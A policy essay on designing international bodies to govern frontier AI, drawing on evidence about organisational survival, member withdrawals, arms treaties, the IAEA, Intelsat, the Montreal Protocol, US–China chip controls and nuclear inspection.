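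Staff can help an organisation last by brokering compromises, finding new tasks and looking for other donors. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other governments to pledge more. But governments also give large staffs to organisations they already value, so members' support may explain part of why well-staffed organisations last.

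Clauses that let members amend a treaty, suspend some of its rules or leave made no clear difference to survival, although negotiators include them to help treaties withstand shocks. Majority voting was associated with a high risk of the body ending in its early years and a lower risk after about a decade. An AI body that chose majority voting to avoid vetoes might therefore be most at risk in its first few years.

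#### Organisations that exist without achieving much

Survival is a low standard, because a body can stay active without achieving its purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations meant to free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as expected from their wealth, distance and shared history. She called it a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than that. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

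Trade depends on many things besides a trade organisation, so this is a crude measure. It also ignores organisations that take on other work. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but it built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

Gray found that organisations were more often alive when their staff could act independently and when the secretariat was in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for hardship postings. An AI safety body would have serious trouble recruiting, because it would compete for staff with the laboratories it tested. A secretariat that could not hire people able to test the newest models might still hold its annual meetings, but it would be a zombie in Gray's sense.

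### When members leave

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and see no rise in recent years. By some calculations, members carried out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. About half of those that left came back. A country that leaves typically wants different policies from the other members and is losing power relative to them, so it bargains by threatening to leave while the threat still carries weight.

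Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied how departures affected the survival of 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. An ordinary member's departure had no clear effect, nor did several departures at once. When a founding member announced it was leaving, the risk of death in the following year was about five times as high. Some of those founders may have left because the organisation was already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact.

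Organisations appeared less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can lead the remaining members to reform or unite, and that powerful leavers often return. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Only 51 organisations lost a powerful member, and five of them eventually died. The estimate implies almost no risk of death after such a departure, probably only because none of the 51 died in the next year. "Powerful" also covers the three largest economies in any organisation, so Indonesia counts as a powerful member of a group of tin producers.

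The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that none of them closed. But they also describe the International Tin Council, which closed in 1990 after the United States declined to sign its new agreement in 1982. Falling tin prices contributed more to its closure than the American departure did.

These studies provide little evidence about a body with one dominant member. Debre and Dijkstra tested whether organisations lasted longer when power was concentrated among their members, and found no significant effect. But they measured power by factors such as military spending, population and steel production, which do not show who controls decisions. Only 36 organisations in the sample died, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a US-led AI body, one state would be the founder, the largest economy, probably the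 main funder and the home of most of the companies under supervision. Too few organisations have had such a leader and then lost it for statistics to settle what would happen if the United States left.

### Can a regime outlive its leader?

Robert Keohane, who named hegemonic stability theory, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a regime can last after the power that built it has declined. Governments that want to cooperate need to know what the others are doing and whether they will keep their promises. A regime gives them shared rules, regular information and a record of who has cheated, and they don't have to negotiate every bargain from scratch. A dominant state may be needed to create a regime, but maintaining one is easier than creating it, so members may keep a regime that they could no longer create.

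The reasoning can be put as a simple comparison. Let v be the yearly value of the existing regime, w the yearly value of a better one, T the number of years the new one would last, and K the cost of negotiating it. Members replace the old regime only if

(w − v) × T > K.

Suppose states get a value of 6 per period (v) from the old regime and would get 8 (w) from a new one. Over 5 periods (T), they would gain 10 by switching but lose 15 (K) in setting up the new regime, so they keep the old one. If the old regime's value falls to 3 per period, the gain rises to 25 and they have reason to start again. Frontier AI makes such a fall likely, because tests and limits go out of date quickly. A body that can update its own rules, rather than needing a new treaty for every change, would keep its value high.

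Keohane assumed that members still had common interests, and he was mainly explaining what happens when a leader grows weaker. For a US-led AI body, the more relevant danger now is that the leader remains strong and turns against its own regime.

#### The dollar and the IMF

Under the system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, governments fixed the value of their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce. The IMF supervised the fixed rates. By 1971 foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States could redeem in gold. On 15 August Richard Nixon ended the gold sales and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, without consulting the IMF.

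Governments agreed on new fixed exchange rates in December 1971, but by the spring of 1973 the main currencies were floating. The IMF's founding articles did not allow floating until members amended them in 1978, so for about five years its most powerful members were breaking the rule it had existed to uphold.

The IMF survived by changing its work. It lent to Britain in 1976 and to Mexico and other indebted countries after 1982, and its lending in the 2008 financial crisis revived it again. This history supports Keohane's argument much better for the organisation than for its rule of fixed exchange rates. Members still wanted a lender and a source of economic information, but they abandoned fixed rates once the United States stopped defending them. The United States also stayed in the IMF and kept its veto, so the case does not show how the Fund would have managed without US membership.

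An AI body's limit on training could likewise end if Washington abandoned it, though the body's testing and incident warnings might continue for decades.

#### The World Trade Organization's appeals judges

A leader can also disable part of an organisation without leaving. A panel of experts decides disputes between members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. Until 2019 its rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them. But appointing a judge requires consensus. American governments of both parties complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed deadlines, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment. In December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case.

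Since then, a government that loses can appeal to a court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without legal force. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about nickel exports, and the United States did it in January 2023 after losing cases about its steel tariffs. Members filed 39 disputes in 2018, an unusually busy year because of those tariffs, and five to ten a year from 2020 to 2024.

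The European Union, China, Canada and others set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body in 2020, under which they take appeals to arbitrators. It now covers more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU state separately. The United States, which caused the problem, has not joined, so the substitute cannot bind it. The WTO still has 166 members and still produces agreements, including one on fishing subsidies that took effect in September 2025. Keohane's argument holds here too, since members rebuilt part of the regime without the leader, though only among governments willing to lose cases.

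An AI safety body would be vulnerable to the same tactic if it needed unanimous consent to appoint its inspectors or judges. A clause letting each one stay in office until the members agree on a successor would be a simple protection. The United States would probably recognize the clause's purpose and might refuse to join a body that included it.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump announced on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both departures took effect in January 2026, after a year's notice. In February 2025 he also ordered a review of every American membership, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). The review led to a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that named 66 bodies for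 the United States to leave or stop funding.

The WHO is the clearest example of how losing a large member affects a body's funding. The United States had paid 22 per cent of members' compulsory dues and been one of the largest voluntary donors. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The US withdrawal was only part of the cause, since other rich countries were also cutting aid. The remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. The WHO can still make rules, but it has fewer staff to carry them out.

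The Paris Agreement depends less on a central budget because each government sets and pursues its own target. The main financial loss came when Trump cancelled about $4 billion that earlier presidents had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. No other government had left by the time the American exit took effect. The United States had left once before, in November 2020, and returned three months later.

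The list of 66 is less drastic than it sounds. About half are UN bodies, and many of the others are forums or partnerships. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are on the list. But the list does include the UN climate convention, which the Paris Agreement is part of, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security. It does not include the network of AI safety institutes.

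Most of these bodies will probably survive. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. A trade or cultural body can work at reduced capacity for a few years until the next US president takes office. A gap of that length would be much more dangerous for frontier AI, because several generations of models could appear before the United States returned.

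### Treaties with only two members

A body with many members can continue after losing one, but an agreement between two states ends when either one leaves. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest comparison for a US–China core. The studies of how long international organisations last exclude these treaties because they cover only organisations with at least three members.

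| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defences | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons in service | 2011–2026 | It expired |

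These four treaties lasted almost 23 years on average, about as long as the organisations that ended. A treaty can also do good that outlasts it. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, which collapsed in 2019.

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the caps. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing signed to replace it, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit.

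New START had no secretariat, only a commission of American and Russian delegates. It had no staff to draft a compromise or remind the governments of the deadline, and no third member to keep the system running while the two quarrelled.

The more members a body cannot survive without, the less likely it is to last, other things being equal. If each such member had a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, a body that depended only on the United States would have a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years. A body that depended on both the United States and China would have a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent chance, assuming their decisions were independent. In reality the probabilities are unknown, and each state's choice affects the other's. But a body that needs both states is exposed to the departure of either, and admitting more members reduces that risk only if the body could still do something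 useful after the United States or China had left.

### What makes exit costly

Leaving an international organization damages a state's reputation for keeping its word, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A very powerful state can withstand this damage more easily than others, so a body that wanted to keep the United States as a member would need additional ways to discourage it from leaving.

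A large budget share for the leader works against durability, because the leader saves money by leaving and the other members bear the cost. If the leader pays a share s of the budget, the others must increase their payments by s ÷ (1 − s) to replace it. The United States paid a quarter of the UN Industrial Development Organization's budget before it left in 1996, so the other members would have had to pay a third more. The organisation cut its staff instead. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of its reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money. If an AI body charged dues in proportion to computing power, the United States would pay about three quarters of them, and the others would have to pay four times as much if it left. A cap of 15 per cent on any member's share would limit that increase to about 18 per cent.

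The leader can also stop paying without leaving. The United States stopped contributing to UNESCO in 2011, seven years before its second departure took effect. A reserve fund large enough to cover a year or two of the budget would protect the body in either case.

Shared physical assets can hold members together if a member that leaves loses the use of them. An AI body might own a secure testing centre with its own chips, open only to members in good standing. The other members could lose a centre in California if the United States left, but they would keep one in Singapore or Switzerland.

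Technical dependence has already kept the United States in one organisation. In 2018 Trump began to withdraw the country from the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. He wanted the United States to bear lower costs, particularly compared with China. Leaving would have forced its postal service to make separate arrangements with other countries. The other members also wanted to keep the system whole, and they agreed to changes before the notice period ran out, so the United States stayed. Dependence on both sides made a settlement possible, but it also let a powerful member get its way.

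In most plans for a US-led AI body, members would rely on American models and chips, so an American exit would hurt them far more than it hurt the United States. The United States would have more to lose by leaving if regulators in Europe, Japan, India and elsewhere accepted a model only after the body had tested it. American companies would then need the body's approval whether or not Washington belonged to it, and would have a strong reason to lobby against leaving.

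Notice periods for withdrawal are usually between six months and a year. The United States announced its first departure from the WHO in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it in January 2021, within the notice year. The same rule did not prevent withdrawal in 2025, because Trump gave notice at the start of his term. Only a notice period of more than four years would always span a presidential election. Few governments would accept rules on their own laboratories for that long, and a government that did could stop cooperating while formally still a member, as Russia did under New START. A compromise would let a member stop following the rules after one year but require it to keep paying dues for four years, which would give the others time to replace the money.

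## Participation: what has brought rival powers in

Discouraging states from leaving an AI safety body helps only if the rival powers have joined it. A rival gives up more than other states when it accepts limits on frontier AI, and it can do more on its own if it refuses. Yet rival powers have joined some international bodies after refusing others that did similar work. Comparing the terms they refused with those they accepted shows what China and the United States might each need to join.

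### A condition for joining

A rival has reason to join a body if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside:

q × R + A − C − S ≥ O.

R is how much the rival values the restraint that other members promise, and q is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that they will keep the promise. A is the value of benefits such as chips or money. C is what the rival loses by restraining itself. S is what it loses by accepting the lead of a dominant state or a hostile majority. O is what it would have if it stayed out.

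O includes anything the rival would enjoy without joining. If American laboratories slowed down whether or not China joined, China would benefit from their restraint either way, so that restraint would give it no reason to join. A penalty that falls only on outsiders lowers O, which makes joining more attractive.

The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, to show how the terms interact. The table covers both the United States and China because a universal or two-power body would have to attract both.

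| Design | State deciding | q | R | A | C | S | Value of joining | O | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led | China | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 1 | No |
| Universal | China | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Universal | United States | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | No |
| Two-power | China | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Two-power | United States | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 2 | No |

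In the US-led body, the loss China would suffer by accepting American leadership (S) keeps it out. If Washington shared enough of the decisions to cut that loss from 4 to 1, China would join for the same offer of technology. If Washington relied on technology alone, it would have to raise the value of its offer from 4 to 7, which becomes harder as Chinese substitutes improve.

The same term keeps the United States out of the universal body, because it would have to accept rules made by a majority of other states. Few of the remaining members have frontier laboratories, so their promised restraint might be worth 1 to China instead of 6. China would still join, mostly for the benefits, because joining would be worth 1.5 and staying out 1. If members tightened the rules and raised the burden of compliance from 1 to 2, the value of joining would fall to 0.5 and China would do better outside.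 A universal body without the United States could therefore keep China only by asking little of it, as WAICO does.

Neither state leads the two-power body, and whether each one joins depends on its confidence in compliance (q). China would join once its confidence reached 0.6. The United States would need 0.9, because it has a larger lead to give up and does better outside the body. So the leading state may need much stronger proof of compliance than the state behind it.

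The condition is useful mainly for asking which terms changed when a rival that had refused to join one body joined another. Governments don't do this arithmetic, and their officials would disagree about every number.

### The Baruch Plan and the founding of the IAEA

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach.

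Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. On 31 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

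Each side's proposal asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and abandon its bomb project, then trust the Americans to disarm. Under Gromyko's, the United States would give up its bombs and trust the Soviet Union not to build any. The two governments had little trust in each other, and neither plan gave them a way to build it gradually.

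Moscow also had a great deal to lose by accepting another country's lead. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, and an authority they controlled would have owned plants inside the Soviet Union. Stalin also expected to do well outside the authority. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the first Soviet test followed four years later.

Dean Acheson, the American official who oversaw the report behind the Baruch Plan, thought Baruch's attack on the veto made a Soviet refusal certain. But the Soviet government expected to have its own bomb within a few years, so it had little reason to accept even a gentler plan. Baruch's terms probably didn't cause the refusal, though they made it easier to justify.

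In December 1953 Dwight Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN. Governments would give some nuclear material to an international agency, which would promote its peaceful use. Moscow at first insisted on a weapons ban before any such agency. In September 1954 the United States said it would go ahead without the Soviet Union, and that month Moscow agreed to resume talks. In October 1956, 81 states approved the statute of the IAEA, which began in July 1957 with both superpowers as members.

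Nearly every term had become more favourable to Soviet membership. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and the agency left Soviet weapons and military plants alone, so Moscow gave up very little by joining. The agency would own no Soviet plants, and Moscow had a seat on its governing board. Staying out had also become less attractive, because it would have let the United States offer nuclear technology to newly independent countries through an agency without Soviet influence.

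The United States and the Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 without promising each other any restraint in building weapons. By then the United States had more than 5,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union several hundred. For some years Soviet delegates, like India's, resisted strict inspections of other countries. The Soviet Union began to support them around 1963, when it was worried that West Germany might get the bomb. The superpowers' shared interest in restraining other countries later gave the agency much of its authority.

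For frontier AI, this suggests that a body that starts with modest work could bring rivals together and take on harder work later. But by the time the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, the arms race that Baruch had wanted to prevent was already under way. A similar delay could be much more dangerous if the main risk is a laboratory losing control of its own model.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

A rival power can also stay out of a body that asks for no restraint. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat to run a shared network of communications satellites. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join. This excluded communist China and East Germany, which were not members of the union, but the Soviet Union was eligible and did not join.

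Intelsat weighted votes by investment, and each country's investment depended on its share of the long-distance telephone traffic that satellites could carry. The American member, the company Comsat, started with about 61 per cent of the votes and also managed the system. Soviet citizens made few international calls, so Moscow would have had hardly any say.

The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat because it would have lacked influence there and could manage without it. Joining would have required little beyond its investment and would have given it satellite links. But it had launched its first Molniya communications satellite in April 1965 and had allies to connect. In August 1968 it proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in which each member would have one vote. Nine communist states signed the founding agreement in November 1971.

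The United States later gave up some control of Intelsat, mainly because its allies pressed for it. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and Intelsat gradually took over its own management from Comsat. The Soviet Union still did not join, since it now had its own system. China joined in 1977 and did not launch its first communications satellite until 1984. Better relations with Washington also contributed, but the contrast suggests that a leader does best to share control before its rival has a good substitute.

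The split did little harm, because the two networks could be used together. From 1978 the emergency hotline between Washington and Moscow ran through one Intelsat circuit and one Soviet satellite circuit. Rival AI bodies could likewise pass incident warnings to each other. Competing standards would be riskier, because a developer could take a model that failed one body's tests to the other for approval. A mild division has already begun. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

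### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows how members can change a treaty's terms to bring in reluctant states. Twenty-four countries signed it in September 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect once eleven states that together used at least two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so the founders needed most of the large users but not every government. It took effect in January 1989.

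China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs per person, but hundreds of millions of their people were likely to buy refrigerators in the following decades. Members offered poorer countries three inducements to join, which affected different parts of the condition for joining.

The treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and provided for later bans on products containing them. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and export markets, but the restrictions would end once it joined. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat grew stronger as membership rose. Once enough countries belonged, the rest did better to join than to trade only with a shrinking group of outsiders.

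The treaty also gave poorer countries with low consumption an extra ten years to comply. In London in June 1990, members created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to safer chemicals. George H. W. Bush's administration had opposed new money until shortly before the meeting. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined.

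The London meeting also introduced the double majority among richer and poorer states. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

These changes made complying cheaper and being outvoted less harmful, increased the benefits of joining, and made staying out worse. They came close together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The fund probably mattered a great deal, because China and India had objected mainly to the cost.

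Two differences from AI make the Montreal Protocol a less encouraging precedent. Chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, so members could stop using them without giving up refrigerators. China was also not competing with the founders to make the most powerful chemical in the world. The Montreal method would suit countries that want AI's benefits better than it would suit a rival racing to build superintelligence, because a few hundred million dollars would do little to persuade that rival to join.

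### China's terms

Chinese officials have not published a list of conditions for joining an AI safety body, but their statements in 2026 were fairly consistent. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called for a governance framework based on consensus and an important role for the UN. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. This was aimed at American export controls, although he did not name them.

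The most specific terms came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that often signals official thinking but doesn't formally speak for the government. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account said in late August that the United States must prove that its companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before the two sides could have "substantive" talks. It also said that all participants should decide together what separates a real security threat from ordinary competition.

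A demand for proof about American companies is about whether China can trust others to show restraint. Washington would struggle to provide that proof while its own testing of models is voluntary and Trump opposes strict rules. But the condition may be easier to meet than it sounds. Chinese rules on frontier models are not very strict either, so "the same rules" could mean weak rules for both countries. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says in DigiChina's *Forum* that China imposes only modest requirements on the general models that underlie AI products.

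The request to draw the security line jointly is about who leads. If Washington alone decided which Chinese uses of AI were dangerous, Beijing would expect it to find danger wherever a Chinese company did well. China does accept talks with the United States. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue marked a shift away from the UN, the foreign ministry answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing seems to want direct talks on the most sensitive matters and equal membership in a wider body.

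China also objects when Washington asks others to choose sides. In August the American government reportedly planned to tell the signatories of its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not belong to duplicative initiatives. A Chinese spokesman replied that every country may choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If Washington enforced the demand, governments that wanted technology from both sides would have to give up one, and the two groups would look more like Intelsat and Intersputnik.

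How much China would value other countries' restraint is less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina, notes that Xi's speech was his first known mention of losing control of AI. She doubts that it shows China's leaders share Western researchers' worry about AI with harmful aims of its own. In September the Chinese government issued a third version of its AI safety framework, with an updated classification of risks, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A pause at an American laboratory would offer a great deal to an official who fears a runaway model, but little to one who mainly fears that AI will spread disinformation or eliminate jobs.

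### Compute, models and chip controls

The UN panel's shares of computing power, about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, because companies often keep their largest machines secret, and Chinese companies have particular reason to. The shares are also based on where machines are located, so China's share leaves out any American chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

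The gap between the models is smaller. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, so Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months, made a year earlier, was still roughly right. Kimi K3 alarmed American policymakers when the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released it in July. The gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than the public models suggest, because no single test measures it and laboratories delay releasing their strongest models.

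Chinese laboratories may have kept up with less compute partly through better methods. The US government also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China calls the accusation an attempt to suppress its companies.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it eased some of these limits in January 2026. For the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had refused licences by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed this to case-by-case review. Nvidia's most advanced chips stayed banned.

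On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the department tightened the controls with a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. According to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other restricted countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion.

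The change followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a 132-page rule meant to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. Companies with sales already in progress have 90 days to get the new licences. The Associated Press said the rule took effect at once, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gave the date as 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

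Some of the new controls on data centres apply above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). This American measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster that size would need about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that went into training DeepSeek-R1. The controls therefore still allow research and smaller models, but training a new frontier model on one cluster below the threshold would be very slow.

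China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump two days later, so the rule didn't stop the talks. It may have made Chinese officials more doubtful about American promises, but there is no good evidence either way.

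### Exclusion as leverage, and as a spur

Supporters of the chip controls argue that they give Washington something to bargain with. In their view, a shortage of chips makes China worse off outside a US-led body, which lowers O and gives China more reason to accept the body's rules. Many members of Congress want even tighter controls. Amodei argued in a September essay that the United States should keep restricting advanced chips, but added that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", ABC News reported. China's foreign ministry condemned the essay, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

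The bargaining argument has a problem if the United States would keep its chip controls in place even after China joined. China would then be short of chips whether or not it joined, so the controls would give it no reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join because joining exempted them from the restrictions. In 2026 Washington made no public offer to lift its chip controls in return for safety commitments.

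Controls could still make Washington more willing to accept limits, because a larger lead would let American laboratories slow down for longer before Chinese ones overtook them. This may be how Amodei's two positions fit together. But the same lead makes the limits less attractive to China, because accepting them would keep it in second place. When the Soviet Union faced that choice in 1946, it chose to catch up rather than accept limits.

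Critics of the controls say they speed up the rival's own industry. The American treatment of Britain, a close ally that had helped build the first atomic bomb, is a good precedent. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nearly all sharing of nuclear secrets. The following January, Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. After Britain also tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States changed the law in 1958 and resumed sharing. Britain had other reasons to want the bomb, but exclusion removed its main reason to rely on the Americans.

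China has responded similarly to chip controls. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Bessent noted that Chinese orders were still low in late 2026. Chinese laboratories that once preferred Nvidia now buy domestic chips, which gives Chinese manufacturers money and experience.

China set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad controls, and would probably have kept investing anyway. Controls on equipment have held its chip industry back. The Dutch company ASML has never been allowed to ship China its most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

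Whether leverage lasts depends on how quickly each side improves. Let D be the yearly loss that the controls cause China today, f the amount by which American progress adds to that loss each year, and g the amount by which Chinese substitutes reduce it. After t years the loss is

D + (f − g) × t.

With invented values of D = 6, f = 1 and g = 2.5, the loss disappears after four years. With f = 2.5 and g = 1, it doubles to 12 in that time. The critics' argument is strongest if exclusion itself greatly raises g. The gap in models has remained a matter of months despite several years of controls, which suggests that D is smaller for models than for chips. The size of the gap without the controls may be more important, but it cannot be inferred from the current gap.

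Xiaomeng Lu says that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern when China's models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If so, a China kept far behind might see less value in joint restraint, so Washington should not expect a weaker China to be a more willing partner. That is still a poor reason to help China catch up, since another frontier laboratory adds to the risk of an accident.

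A better offer would start small and let each side stop if the other broke its word. The Montreal fund paid for projects one at a time, so a government that failed to deliver risked losing the next payment. Washington could similarly license a limited amount of computing power in return for a specific step, such as reporting serious incidents or letting outside experts test a model before its release. Renting out access would suit this better than selling chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, but nobody can take back a chip after it reaches China. The November rule restricts this kind of access, but its requirement that data centres identify their users would also make licensed access easier to manage.

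## Verification: who could check, and who would believe the result

If Washington rented computing power to China in return for safety measures, someone would have to confirm that Chinese laboratories had taken them. Beijing would want the same proof about American laboratories. Governments have opened some of their most secret work to inspectors before, but the inspectors sometimes missed breaches, and other governments sometimes refused to act on the ones they found.

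### What nuclear inspectors count

IAEA safeguards begin with a declaration. A government lists its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. At a plant that handles plutonium they work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Every measurement has error, so the result is rarely zero and the agency has to decide how large a gap matters. Its unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both amounts allow for losses in manufacturing.

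In 1977 the IAEA's advisers proposed targets for how quickly inspectors should detect a missing significant quantity, how likely they should be to detect it (90 to 95 per cent), and how many false alarms they could tolerate. These were guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Accounting alone cannot meet these targets at a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras, seals and frequent visits help to make up for this. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

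Accounting also cannot find material that a government never declared. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked towards a bomb in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. One inspector called these "dream conditions for verification" in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Iraq still stripped uranium-enrichment equipment out of two sites and kept inspectors away from the hiding places, according to an official account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq issued a fuller declaration in July 1991, after a confrontation with inspectors at Falluja, but still denied what its weapons plant at Al Atheer was for.

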